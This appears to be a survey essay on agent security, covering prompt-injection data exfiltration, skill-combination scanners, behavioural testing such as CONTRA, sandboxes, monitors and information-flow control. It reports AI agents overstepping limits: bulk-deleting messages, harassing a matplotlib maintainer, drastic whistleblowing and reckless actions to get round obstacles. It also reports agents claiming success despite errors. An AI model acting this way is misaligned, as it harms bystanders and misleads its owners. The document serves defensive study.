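The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes the best-known pattern in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warns against giving one agent all of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Language models cannot reliably tell the owner's instructions from a stranger's, so an attacker could use prompt injection to make such an agent fetch the private data and send it away. In Spera's terms, this is one rule with three preconditions.

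Willison is particularly concerned about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. A vendor can close a leak in its own product but has no control over what else a user installs. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

Six weeks later Invariant Labs (2025), a research division of the security company Snyk, announced toxic flow analysis, an automatic search for such combinations. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two steps. The program first builds a flow graph of the sequences in which the agent might use its tools, and labels each tool with properties such as how far to trust the content it brings in, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. It then searches the graph for sequences that would break security, scores them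 and warns the user.

A flaw in the way agents used GitHub's official MCP server is an example of what an analysis of the whole installed set should find. The server let an agent do three things that are each a normal part of working with GitHub: read public issues, read the owner's private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes). Because anyone can write a public issue, an attacker could plant instructions in one and wait for an agent to read them, collect private data and expose it in a pull request.

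Invariant Labs stresses that an agent may combine its tools in any way at run time, so an analyst has to consider every possible subset, and thirty tools have more than a billion. But the program does not have to check each one separately, because the graph of all the tools already contains every sequence that uses only some of them.

The tool reads the set-up of programs such as Cursor and Claude Desktop from the user's machine, and the method can also use data from running agents. The tool was an early preview in July 2025, and neither announcement included accuracy figures. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), an entry in the consultancy's regular review of new technologies, called the approach promising but still at an early stage.

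The trifecta is both too broad and too narrow as a general test for dangerous configurations. A tool that reads and sends email supplies all three ingredients by itself, so a strict search would flag almost any useful personal assistant. But the trifecta only describes cases with an attacker. The accidental version of the backup leak involves no untrusted content, so a search that requires all three ingredients would miss it.

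### Tracing connections between skills

In the composite analysis by Gandhi and colleagues, the scanner examines the skill a user wants to install together with those already installed. It looks for actual connections between skills as well as dangerous combinations of labels.

The scanner first records what each skill reads, writes, runs and sends. It draws these records from scripts, code examples, declarations and ordinary prose, and marks those inferred from prose as low confidence. It also labels each skill according to whether it handles sensitive data, takes in untrusted input, sends data out, runs shell commands or calls other skills.

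The scanner then links skills whose records match. If one skill writes a file or sets an environment variable (a named setting that programs on a machine can share) and another skill reads it, the scanner links the two. It also links a skill to any other skill it invokes by name. Finding the link in the backup example requires an optional setting that also matches on directories, because the debugging skill uploads whatever recent files it finds and does not name the archive.

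For file and variable links, the scanner checks what the receiving script does with the content. Showing a shared file to the user is much less worrying than running it as code, inserting it into a command or treating it as instructions to the agent.

Some hand-offs between skills don't go through a shared file or variable. A skill that lists old files may return their names to the agent, which passes them to another skill that deletes whatever it receives. Or one skill may return "approved", and another may go ahead only because it was told that someone had approved. Gandhi and colleagues call the first a target hand-off and the second a decision hand-off. The scanner looks for both with fixed tests on the skills' code, tool names and wording. A language model can then read all the skills together and propose further links, with a reason for each.

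Seven rules run over the finished graph, and the longest paths they consider have six links:

| Rule | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | A path from a skill that reads sensitive data to one that sends data out |
| Sensitive consumption | A skill that uses a shared file or variable as code, in a command, as instructions or as a web destination |
| Input reachability | A path along which untrusted content can reach such a use or influence another skill through the agent's context |
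| Target hand-off | A skill that selects targets for another skill to change |
| Decision hand-off | A skill whose verdict lets another skill act |
| Permission mismatch | A skill that invokes another whose declared permissions are unknown or go beyond its own |
| Undeclared capabilities | A single skill that does something its own declaration leaves out |

The data exfiltration rule doesn't require untrusted input, so it covers accidental leaks as well as attacks. If the path includes untrusted input, the scanner can raise the severity from high to critical.

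Finally, the scanner can check each suspected path with a model, in the same way as a finding in a single skill. For every link in the path, the quotations must show that one skill produces the content, that the next skill uses it, and that the agent can pass it between them without the user choosing that particular value.

This method uses connections, unlike SkillReact, another set-level tool, which Gandhi and colleagues describe as comparing the skills' combined capabilities with a list of unsafe patterns. A graph of files can distinguish a backup skill that writes to the shared cache from one that writes to a private folder, which a list of capabilities cannot do. The graph method is more precise, but it also has more ways to miss something. For example, if a script works out a file name only when it runs, the static part of the analysis has no name to match.

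Attackers can assemble harmful chains from skills that each pass their own scan, which is another reason for defenders to analyse the whole set.

### Accuracy, and how much of it comes from a model

Gandhi and colleagues tested the composite analysis on 1,325 sets of skills, 668 of them risky, mostly from the benchmark SCR-Bench. It flagged 665 of the risky sets and 9 of the 657 safe ones, for a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 99.6%.

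The graph seems to help mainly by preventing false alarms. A language model that read each set without a graph and gave a verdict found nearly as many risky sets, 657, but also flagged 362 of the safe ones. The scanner SkillsGuard, in its most sensitive mode, found 663 and wrongly flagged 214.

An ablation, in which the researchers switched off parts of the scanner to measure what each one contributes, used 267 of the risky sets and 218 safe ones:

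| Parts in use | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 54.7% | 0% |
| Fixed rules and links proposed by a model | 99.2% | 7.0% |
| The same, with the final check | 95.4% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules found 146 of the 267 risky sets with no false alarms. All 146 were among the 150 pairs in which one skill's capability feeds another's, with data or a target passing between them. The rules found none of the other 117 pairs, in which the skills create confusion about what the user has authorised. The danger in those pairs is that one skill accepts another's claim without checking it.

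Nearly all the remaining recall comes from a language model reading the skills' text. One of the two dangerous combinations that the scanner found in public repositories also depended on this reading, because the skills shared no file or variable. The links a model proposes are interpretations, and they may differ between models, as verdicts on single skills do. The proof behind set-level analysis is exact, but about half of the detections in this test relied on these interpretations, which nobody can prove.

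The headline figures also appear to leave out the final check. With it, the scanner missed about 12 of the 267 risky sets in the ablation, compared with three of 668 in the main test. A user who wants fewer false alarms can therefore expect a recall nearer 95% than 99.6%, at least on these two types. The test sets were also small, mostly pairs, and half were risky by design. These conditions differ from those of an owner with forty skills, nearly all of them harmless together.

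The scanner covers skills but not the owner's personality and memory files. Analysts could add these files to its graph, and a node for them to Spera's hypergraph. The model is harder to add. Both methods work out what an agent could do with what it has, so they give the same result whether the model would upload a private key it saw in a support bundle or stop on seeing it.

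## The case for testing how the assembled agent behaves

Sonoscli, a popular skill on ClawHub, lets an agent control a loudspeaker. The agent must be able to change the volume, and a command for a pleasant level probably differs from one for a painful level only in a number. A per-artifact scan would find a volume command, which is expected in a speaker skill. A set-level analysis would add that the agent can set the volume, which the owner already knew and wanted. Nöther and colleagues found a configuration in which an agent with this skill turned the speaker up to unsafe levels, even though their search rules prohibited requests for this in any file or task.

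People who favour behavioural testing argue that some harmful behaviour cannot be detected by inspecting an agent's files or any list of its capabilities. Whether it occurs depends on the model's disposition, meaning its tendency to carry out or refuse harmful actions it is able to take, and on how the model interprets settings that look ordinary to a human reader. They conclude that detecting such behaviour requires running the assembled agent.

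### How CONTRA searches

Owners can write anything in an agent's personal files, so no tester could run every configuration. CONTRA, a program by Nöther and colleagues, searches for dangerous ones. Each search needs a skill and a target action, which is a specific harm that the skill makes possible. The researchers took the 473 most downloaded skills on ClawHub and had Gemma4-31b, an open-weight model from Google, propose two to five target actions for each and rate their severity. After they dropped the mildest actions, those rated 1 or 2, they had 1,590 to test.

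For the speaker skill, one target action was to raise the volume to unsafe levels. The search starts with a fresh OpenClaw installation and an innocent task, such as a request to play music. An orchestrating model reads the files, identifies circumstances that might lead to the target action and proposes five different changes, each to a single file or to the task. A smaller model drafts each change. The changes must resemble something a real owner might write. They must not contain prompt injections or other manipulation, or tell the agent to perform the target action.

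CONTRA then runs the agent once with each change. A model reads the skill and creates simulated tools, which are either short Python functions with prepared answers or a language model that imitates the tool's output. The simulated speaker, for example, returns a new volume without playing any sound. Another model normally plays the owner, who can answer questions and grant or refuse permission. If the search has edited the heartbeat file, the agent instead starts as it would on a schedule, though it can still message the owner.

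Finally, a judge model reads the whole run, including the agent's reasoning, and decides whether the target action took place. It also rates the run's safety from 1 (severely unsafe) to 5 (safe). The search succeeds only if the action took place and the rating is 3 or lower. The researchers added the rating because the judge had been counting actions the owner had explicitly authorised.

After a failure, CONTRA stores the configuration with a score, then picks a stored configuration to change next. The score is *h* = *s* × ln *P*, where *s* is the safety rating and *P* is the judge's probability that the target action occurred. Suppose that in one run the agent turns the speaker up slightly more than anyone wanted, and the judge gives a *P* of 0.3 and a rating of 3. The score is about −3.6. In another run the agent plays music at a normal volume, and the judge gives a *P* of 0.01 and a rating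 of 5, for a score of about −23. CONTRA makes a fifth of its choices at random and the rest with weights proportional to e^(0.4*h*). If only these two configurations were stored, it would choose the first about 90% of the time.

The search stops at the first success or after 25 rounds, by which time it has tried 125 configurations.

### What the search found

CONTRA got the agent to carry out 39.2% of the target actions, and at least one action for 75.1% of the skills. On average, a successful search took eight rounds and ended with a configuration that differed from a fresh installation in 2.5 files. Changing one file was enough for only 8.3% of the target actions. Most successes needed two or three changed files, and none needed more than five. This is roughly what one would expect if the harm comes from combinations, although part of the increase in successes beyond one file must reflect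 extra attempts, since changes accumulate over the rounds.

The success rate for eliciting actions rose with their severity, from 33.8% at severity 3 to 44.7% at severity 4 and 45.2% for the 62 actions at severity 5. Skills for media, automation and the web did worst, and those for commerce and communication did best.

A separate judge also inspected the successful configurations for direct instructions and adversarial tricks. It rated 8.2% of them malicious, and none of those that led to a severity-5 action.

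On the 100 most downloaded skills, Nöther and colleagues compared CONTRA with ClawHub's existing scans and with two familiar ways of attacking an agent:

| Method | Skills flagged, or made to misbehave | Target actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 15% | Not applicable |
| OpenClaw's language-model scan | 38% | Not applicable |
| Asking the agent directly for the harmful action | 3% | 1.3% |
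| Prompt injection in a tool's output | 25% | 7.8% |
| CONTRA | 80% | 38.2% |

The 15% and 38% figures support only the narrow point that a clean scan does not predict good behaviour. They do not show that the scans failed at CONTRA's task, because the scans look for malicious content, as the researchers acknowledge.

The third row is more surprising. When a user directly asked for the harmful action, the agent nearly always refused, but it took many of the same actions when they looked like the next step in a job. Refusing blatant requests is evidently a different skill from noticing that an ordinary job has gone too far, and a developer who tested only the first would be falsely reassured. Nöther and colleagues conclude that a misconfigured agent is a substantially greater risk than one under attack. The table only weakly supports this, because CONTRA had up to 125 attempts at each action,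 while there was apparently no comparable search for effective injections, and a persistent attacker would also try more than once.

### How ordinary settings went wrong

Four patterns recurred across the skills. In the first, the agent took a vague instruction to an extreme without asking what the owner meant, and deleted files or messages in bulk. For example, with the Slack skill, which connects an agent to a workplace chat service, CONTRA added a "Digital Hygiene" principle to the soul file. The principle presented deleting things unprompted as part of being a competent assistant. CONTRA also added a recurring Slack clean-up to the heartbeat file, and the agent then deleted messages in bulk.

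In another pattern, the agent made a mistake with a tool and did more damage trying to fix it. For instance, after sending a message to the wrong person, it sent many follow-up emails. In milder cases, the agent claimed success despite errors.

When the user's instructions conflicted with a safety procedure, the agent also tended to follow the user without mentioning the conflict. In one run, it retrieved a tool description that warned against a command for security reasons and offered a safer one, but it used the unsafe command anyway.

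Scheduled runs led to more unconfirmed actions than direct requests did, because the agent was reluctant to contact the owner. In one run of a weather skill, the heartbeat file contained instructions to check raw forecasts for signs of extreme risk, such as drops in pressure, and to warn the owner. The agent issued alarming warnings that the data did not support. In another case, it saved a new weather image to the machine's root directory at every run, with no safeguard against filling the disk. Of all successful configurations, 68.7% included a change to the heartbeat file. This share is consistent with what the researchers saw in individual runs, but it doesn't prove on its own that schedules are dangerous, since the search may just have edited the file often.

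CONTRA's two searches failed to make a calendar skill delete the wrong event or create duplicates. But neither search changed the soul or heartbeat file, so the calendar skill was never tested with the two edits that contributed most to harmful behaviour elsewhere. The Slack agent impersonated a user in public channels after two rounds with no change to its configuration files, so it is unclear how much of the harmful behaviour comes from the model alone.

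A related effect occurs in agents that only converse. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how an agent that adapts to what it remembers about its user can begin to give unsafe answers. In one example, notes about the user's hiking lead the agent to misread a question it would otherwise have answered sensibly.

### What a successful search proves

A search proves that a harmful configuration exists without measuring how many owners have one. CONTRA typically went through about 40 configurations before it succeeded, choosing each change to elicit the target action and building on near misses. Owners don't write soul files that way, so the 75.1% figure is not even a rough estimate of the share of installations in danger.

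The result would still be worrying if the configurations were ones a sensible owner might easily write, and some are. Asking an agent to warn you about dangerous weather, for example, is a normal request. The "Digital Hygiene" principle is more doubtful, because it explicitly discouraged the agent from asking for confirmation. Praising unprompted deletion and scheduling a clean-up comes close to ordering the deletion, and a stricter reader would probably classify more than 8.2% of the successes as malicious. Nöther and colleagues report a human check on the judge that assessed the runs, but not on the one that assessed the configurations.

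The program stops at the first positive verdict, so even a rare error by its judge has up to 125 chances to occur. But the judge made few errors when the researchers compared it with human labels on 100 runs it had marked as successes and 100 it had marked as failures. It was right in 98.5% of them, which leaves three errors. Even if all three were false successes, 97 of the 100 successes would be correct.

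Simulated tools are a more serious weakness. Many skills control live services or physical devices, so the researchers had good reason to simulate the tools, but the agent was responding to a model's prediction of what a tool would return. This especially affects the pattern in which a tool error sets off a chain of worse actions, since real tools may fail differently.

Gemma4-31b also proposed the target actions, directed the search, ran the agent and judged the result. The results don't seem to depend on it being unusually good at finding its own weaknesses, because the success rate was higher with three of the four other models tested as the agent. On 25 skills and 77 target actions, with Gemma still directing and judging, the rate was 39.0% for an agent running Gemma, 32.5% for GLM-4.7-flash, 45.5% for Nemotron-Cascade-2, 46.8% for GPT-OSS-20b and 75.3% for Ministral-3-14b. But these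 are all fairly small models, and many people run their agents on much stronger ones.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partly answers both objections. The study tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI on working Ubuntu desktops with real applications. Its program, AutoElicit, takes 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark for such agents, and rewords the user's instruction without changing the configuration. Language models check that each new wording is realistic, has a safe interpretation and doesn't ask for the harm. In one case, a user wanted a restricted account for remote access to a machine, and the agent turned on password logins for the entire machine, which made every account easier to attack.

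When tasks were reworded over up to ten rounds, Claude 4.5 Haiku caused harm in 72.5% of the scenarios that used basic system tools and 60.8% of those that spanned several applications. The researchers counted only tasks that had caused no harm in repeated runs with their original wording. OpenAI's agent, Operator, caused harm somewhat more often, in 81.6% and 67.8% of scenarios respectively. The program's evaluator rated the harm as high or critical in roughly a tenth of Haiku's scenarios.

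A stronger model was no safer. Claude 4.5 Opus caused harm in about 86% of 120 sampled scenarios. The researchers then took the scenarios that had gone worst with Haiku and repeated the search with two Opus models. People confirmed harm from Claude 4.5 Opus in 57% to 80% of these scenarios, depending on the type of task and the model that did the rewording. Claude 4.6 Opus caused harm in 70% to 80%, though these results had a lighter human screening.

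These figures may also be too high. Three researchers reviewed a selection of the evaluator's positive verdicts and upheld 79.5%, so about a fifth of the automatic successes may be wrong. AutoElicit also searches through rewordings, and in most successful cases the first one had not been enough. Still, Jones and colleagues used real software and more capable models and found, as CONTRA did, that vague requests to clean something up led to excessive deletion. That makes it hard to dismiss CONTRA's first pattern as a product of fake tools or of Gemma.

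Nöther and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that they tested each skill alone. CONTRA combines one skill with personal files and a task, so in its current form it could not have found the leak between the backup skill and the debugging skill.

### The MJ Rathbun incident

All of these harms took place in a laboratory, but in February 2026 an agent caused one in public. Using the name MJ Rathbun, it submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request as a matter of routine, because the project requires a human who can show they understand any new code.

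The agent responded with a blog post attacking Shambaugh. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent looked through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, searched for personal information about him, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact. It linked to the post in the discussion of the rejected change. It later apologised and went on submitting code to other projects.

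At first nobody knew who ran the agent or what was in its configuration. Shambaugh considered two explanations in a second post. Someone might have told the agent to retaliate, in a message or in its soul file. Or ordinary lines, such as OpenClaw's default advice to have opinions and be resourceful, might have led to the attack once the agent treated the rejection as an obstacle to its purpose.

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward with an anonymous statement. Shambaugh published and examined it in a post, *The Operator Came Forward* (2026), and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, keeps a copy of the post. Almost everything known about the configuration comes from the operator's statement, which nobody can verify.

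By that account, the agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine, had its own accounts, and rotated among models from several providers. The operator told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, to set up its own scheduled jobs for most of this, and to blog often about its work. The operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have said afterwards only that the agent should act more professionally.

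The soul file the operator supplied is an edited copy of OpenClaw's default. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to hold strong opinions, not to back down when it is right, and to champion free speech. It also forbids obnoxious behaviour and leaks of private information, and allows everything else. Shambaugh pointed out that the file shows no sign of a jailbreak, the kind of elaborate prompt people use to get around a model's safety training.

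If the account is true, a scanner had almost nothing to find. The file is brash, but owners are free to give an agent a brash personality. Publishing to a blog and commenting on GitHub were the agent's job, so nothing in a list of its capabilities would have looked unusual. The isolated machine protected the operator's data, as intended, but it could not protect Shambaugh's reputation. The combination also looks a lot like CONTRA's successful configurations. It included a personality file that encouraged boldness, recurring work that ran without a new request each time, and an owner who discouraged questions.

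A behavioural test might well have caught it. Maintainers often reject code, so a tester who ran this agent against a simulated GitHub would probably have included a rejection. But one or two runs might have produced nothing worse than a sulky comment. The soul file might also have been different on the first day, because the agent could edit it and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not backing down had appeared.

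Whether the agent acted alone is still uncertain. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that it did, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that no agent was involved. The original request, the attack and the apology fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests autonomy. The research and two posts of about 1,000 words also came too fast for a person working by hand, and their style differs sharply from the operator's. But the operator could have made up the soul file, no logs exist beyond the public GitHub activity, and the agent kept running for days after the attack. Willison (2026) thought that an OpenClaw agent might do this unprompted, but noted that prompting one to do it is trivial.

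The agent's exact degree of autonomy matters a good deal here, although Shambaugh argues that it matters little to the targets, because low-effort harassment is a threat either way. If the operator ordered the attack, this was deliberate misuse, which has little to do with harmless parts combining badly. At odds of three to one, the incident illustrates well what behavioural testers worry about, but it is weak evidence for how often it happens. Nobody can rerun the configuration to find out, because the operator has not identified the model in use at the time.

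### An earlier warning about bold instructions

Nine months earlier, Anthropic had described a similar interaction in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on tests of the model. When testers gave the model access to a command line, put it in a situation where its users were doing something seriously wrong, and added a line such as "take initiative" or "act boldly" to its instructions, it frequently took drastic steps. It locked users out of systems or sent evidence to journalists and law enforcement.

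In one simulation, the model was working as an assistant at a pharmaceutical company when it found falsified safety data from a clinical trial. It emailed regulators and copied a journalists' tip line before the simulated user could intervene. Anthropic thought such whistleblowing was perhaps appropriate in principle but likely to go wrong if the agent had incomplete or misleading information, and it advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action.

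The behaviour had appeared before. In 414 conversations from an automated audit, a classifier found 58 surprising and drastic actions by Claude Opus 4 that nobody had directly prompted, compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. Anthropic later stressed that whistleblowing of this kind had appeared only in tests with unusually broad tool access and special instructions to take initiative. That was reasonable reassurance in May 2025, but by early 2026 hobbyists were deliberately giving OpenClaw agents much the same combination of access and instructions.

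Later models have kept some of this tendency, though Anthropic now describes it as cutting corners rather than dramatic interventions. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the model its best-aligned so far but noted that, like Claude Opus 4.6, it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles to a task. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Studies of the model's internals indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them.

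### Running one skill in a sandbox

A tester can also run a single skill and look for known kinds of damage, much as antivirus companies run suspicious programs on an isolated machine. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, SkillDetonate, built at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology to detect malicious skills, including those disguised from scanners.

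SkillDetonate installs the skill in a sandbox with an ordinary agent, lets the agent follow the instructions, and records operating-system activity. If the skill creates further instructions as it runs, the agent follows those too. When anything tries to read a sensitive file, such as an SSH key, the sandbox returns a unique marker instead of the real secret. The system then tracks the marker. If a program reads a marked file, every file it writes later also counts as marked, so compressing or encrypting the data does not remove the mark. Because the model sees only the marker, any later output that contains it must have come from the sensitive file.

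Two rules determine the verdict. The first forbids marked data from reaching any outside address not on an approved list. The second forbids the skill from writing outside approved folders, or installing or running programs from untrusted sources. Applying these rules doesn't require a model to assess whether the behaviour was acceptable.

SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of the attacks in a synthetic benchmark, with a false positive rate of 2.0%, and 87.3% in tests based on 622 real malicious skills. Without data tracking, the false positive rate rose to 16.0%, because a legitimate skill that reads a sensitive file or opens a connection then looks like one that steals data. A test takes about two and a half minutes per skill, which is short enough for a registry to test each new release. CONTRA needs around eight hours on a high-end graphics processor per skill.

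In most of the real attacks that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out, so there was nothing to record. An agent running on another model might carry it out. Ji and colleagues propose using an agent trained to follow every instruction it meets, which would uncover more of what a skill could do but provide less evidence of what a normal agent would do with it.

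The other limit is that SkillDetonate tests a single skill. Neither the backup skill nor the debugging skill would leak a key when run alone, though the backup skill's write to the shared cache might break the rule about approved folders. If a tester installed both skills in the same sandbox and asked for a backup and then a support bundle, the marker should travel from the key to the archive and on to the public clipboard service, and SkillDetonate would report it. The method doesn't rule this out, but someone still has to choose which skills to install together and which tasks to try.

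Even then, the loudspeaker problem would go undetected. Turning up the volume doesn't disclose a secret or write to a forbidden folder, so neither rule applies. To catch it, a tester would have to anticipate the problem and set a volume limit, or rely on a judge model to classify the volume as excessive.

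## The case for limiting and monitoring the agent while it runs

A check made just before an agent uploads a support bundle can use everything that determines whether the upload does harm: the model the owner chose, the task, the current wording of the personality file, and whether the bundle contains a private key. Earlier checks have to rely on assumptions about some of these.

On this view, safety should rest on limiting what the agent can do and monitoring what it does. A limit on uploads applies whether the agent is acting on an attacker's instructions, a soul file that encourages boldness or a misread request, so it works without anyone having to predict which combination of parts will cause harm. The main difficulty is deciding which actions to stop.

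### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox enforces limits through the operating system rather than through the agent's instructions. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, used a sandbox called nono, which uses the system's kernel to control which files and network connections an agent can reach. Nothing inside the sandbox can loosen the restrictions during a session, and every program the agent starts inherits them. Gore combined nono with skill scanning and tool restrictions in a coding agent that users can install with one command, and reached an adjusted score of 100% on 23 tests. The tests checked only whether each control worked at all, so the score is little evidence of how the controls would perform in harder cases.

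A network allowlist names the addresses that an agent may contact. Restricting these addresses limits the agent because most of its effects on the world eventually require an outgoing request, according to the survey of such defences in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). An allowlist without the public clipboard service would stop the leak from the backup and debugging skills, whatever the bundle contained.

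These limits are coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected prompt can still get sensitive data out in a plausible message. Uchibeke (2026) argues more generally in *Before the Tool Call* that a sandbox contains the damage but doesn't prevent unauthorised actions inside it. People also misconfigure sandboxes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company's models used several misconfigurations during evaluations, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

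### Permissions and approvals

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there. Giving each skill its own permissions, as phones do for apps, would be more precise but hard to enforce. A phone's operating system can identify which app made a request, but an agent's tool call comes from a model that may have read several skills in one context, and the program running the agent often can't identify which of them prompted the call.

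Even perfect permissions per skill would not stop the backup leak, because neither skill exceeds what its job requires.

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for OpenClaw, ties permissions to the task instead. The model drafts a set of rules before its first tool call, when it has read the owner's request but no outside content. For a request to summarise some blog posts and save the result, the rules allow one web address, one folder, and the tools for fetching, reading and writing. The owner can edit these rules. ClawGuard adds them to a baseline that no task can override, which includes a ban on opening the folder that holds SSH keys.

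ClawGuard then classifies each call as allowed, denied or ambiguous. A call that no rule covers is ambiguous and waits for the owner's decision. If the owner doesn't answer in time, ClawGuard blocks the call.

If the backup skill's command names the SSH folder, the baseline rule blocks a backup the owner asked for. If a script opens the folder internally, the command may not mention it, leaving the rule nothing to match.

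Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for when an agent needs supervision at all. It adapts Willison's lethal trifecta. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

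An email assistant has all three. Its developer could drop A by letting it read messages only from trusted senders, or drop B by running it without real data. The developer could also restrict C by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft. An agent can also change which of the three it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

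Because C covers any change of state, the rule applies to deletion as well as leaks. But like the trifecta, it misses the accidental version of the backup leak. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks the rule doesn't cover.

### Checks on each tool call

An agent can cause harm with a tool it is allowed to use. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents on server clusters, gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a service run. Setting the number to zero shuts the service down, so the system has to check the tool's arguments as well as whether the tool is approved.

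The loudspeaker skill has the same structure. A volume cap would prevent the painful setting even if nobody worked out why the model chose it. The same design includes rate limits, which would have cut short the bulk deletions that Nöther and colleagues found. It also pairs tools that act with tools that only propose, so most changes go through a system that keeps a history and can reverse them.

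*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a firewall for agents that places such a check between the model and its tools. When the model produces a call, the firewall pauses the agent and extracts all the text in the arguments, including text in nested structures. It compares the text with 22 patterns, such as paths to key files and suspicious database commands, and then applies the operator's policies. It blocks calls that violate a policy, holds high-risk calls for up to five minutes for a person to decide, and lets the rest through. Each log entry is signed and depends on the previous one, so anyone checking the log later can detect tampering.

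A monitor can also learn what an agent normally does. Agent-Sentry, one of the systems in the survey of coding-agent defences, builds a baseline from an agent's past runs and flags departures from it. On two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful prompt injections and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. In principle, this could catch a harm that nobody had thought to write a rule against. But when an owner has just installed a second skill, there are no past runs of the new combination to learn from.

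### Labels that travel with the data

The most important fact in the backup example is that the bundle contains something made from a private key, and none of these checks uses that fact. Information-flow control tracks it by attaching a label to each piece of data and carrying the label through every copy and calculation.

Suppose the label R(*x*) is the set of people allowed to read *x*. Anything made from both *x* and *y* gets the label R(*x*) ∩ R(*y*), so only people allowed to read both may read the result. The agent may send *z* to a set of recipients *Q* only if *Q* ⊆ R(*z*), meaning every recipient is allowed to read *z*.

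Take a private key that only the owner may read and a crash log that anyone may read:

| Step | Who may read the data | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The backup skill reads the key | Owner | Allow |
| It writes an archive containing the key to the shared cache | Owner | Allow |
| The debugging skill bundles the archive with the crash log | Owner | Allow |
| It uploads the bundle to a public clipboard service | Owner, but the recipients are everyone | Block |

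The system stops the fourth step before anything leaves the machine. The backup still works, as does the debugging skill when the cache holds only logs. Stopping the step doesn't require anyone to know that the two skills interact, whereas a set-level analysis has to find that connection in advance.

This depends on the label staying with the data. If the owner makes the backup in the morning and asks for help in the afternoon, a system that tracks data only within one task will treat the archive as a new, unlabelled file. The label also has to carry over when an ordinary program compresses the data. SkillDetonate's broad marking rule ensures that, but in daily use it would sometimes label a harmless log as private, and the owner would have to release it by hand. Someone also has to label the key first. That is easy for a file in a known folder but much harder for a sentence about the owner's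 divorce in a memory file.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to do this for agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it divides the work between two models. A privileged model turns the owner's request into a plan without reading any untrusted data. A quarantined model reads that data but can't use tools. A separate program runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks the security policy before every tool call. If a malicious web page supplies a different recipient for an email, the policy can block the message because the address came from that page. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, with comparable task performance.

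Zhao and colleagues consider CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance, incompatible with open-ended agents that choose their tool calls as they go. An OpenClaw agent works this way when it opens a skill halfway through a job. Its planner can't follow the skill's instructions without reading them, and reading them means a stranger's text can shape the plan.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

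In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a single run and stopping it when necessary. A run is a sequence of actions, and a policy is a test that each run passes or fails. The monitor can observe only the actions so far, but it must stop every run that would fail without stopping any that would pass. This is possible only if each failing run reaches a definite point after which nothing could make it pass. Such policies are called safety properties, a narrower notion than everyday safety.

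One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a certain file. A monitor can enforce this with only two states. It moves to the second when the program reads the file, and from then on it stops any attempt to send. A requirement that the agent eventually tell its owner what it deleted is not a safety property, because an agent that has said nothing so far might still report later. Adding a deadline, such as the start of the next task, makes it a safety property.

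The result sets an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce. In practice, the monitor must also recognise that an action breaks the policy and intercept it in time. "Never publish a defamatory post" is a safety property, because publishing one such post violates it whatever happens afterwards, but no simple rule can recognise defamation.

Secrecy raises a further problem because many information-flow policies concern several runs at once, as Michael Clarkson and Schneider later showed. They called such policies hyperproperties. Noninterference, for example, requires that two runs look the same to an outsider if they differ only in their secrets.

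Suppose an assistant can see its owner's medical appointments, and a stranger asks to meet on Tuesday at ten. The assistant replies that the owner is busy. That reply contains no medical data, but it reveals something if the assistant would have accepted had there been no appointment. To find out, the monitor would have to compare this run with a hypothetical one in which the owner had no appointment.

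The monitor therefore has to enforce an approximate rule. It can block every message once the agent has opened the calendar, which also blocks replies that the calendar didn't affect. Or it can track only data that the agent copies, which lets through a refusal that reveals what is in the calendar. Language models make this choice harder, because anything a model writes after reading a secret may depend on it. CaMeL reduces the problem by keeping untrusted data away from the planner. But its plans are written in restricted Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that features such as exceptions still prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

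A defence can get around the limit by running the agent more than once. MELON, one of the systems that Zhao and colleagues compared with ClawGuard, repeats a run with the owner's request masked. If the same suspicious call appears again, the request probably did not cause it. This method detects injected instructions but not leaked secrets, and each comparison requires an extra run.

### Measured performance

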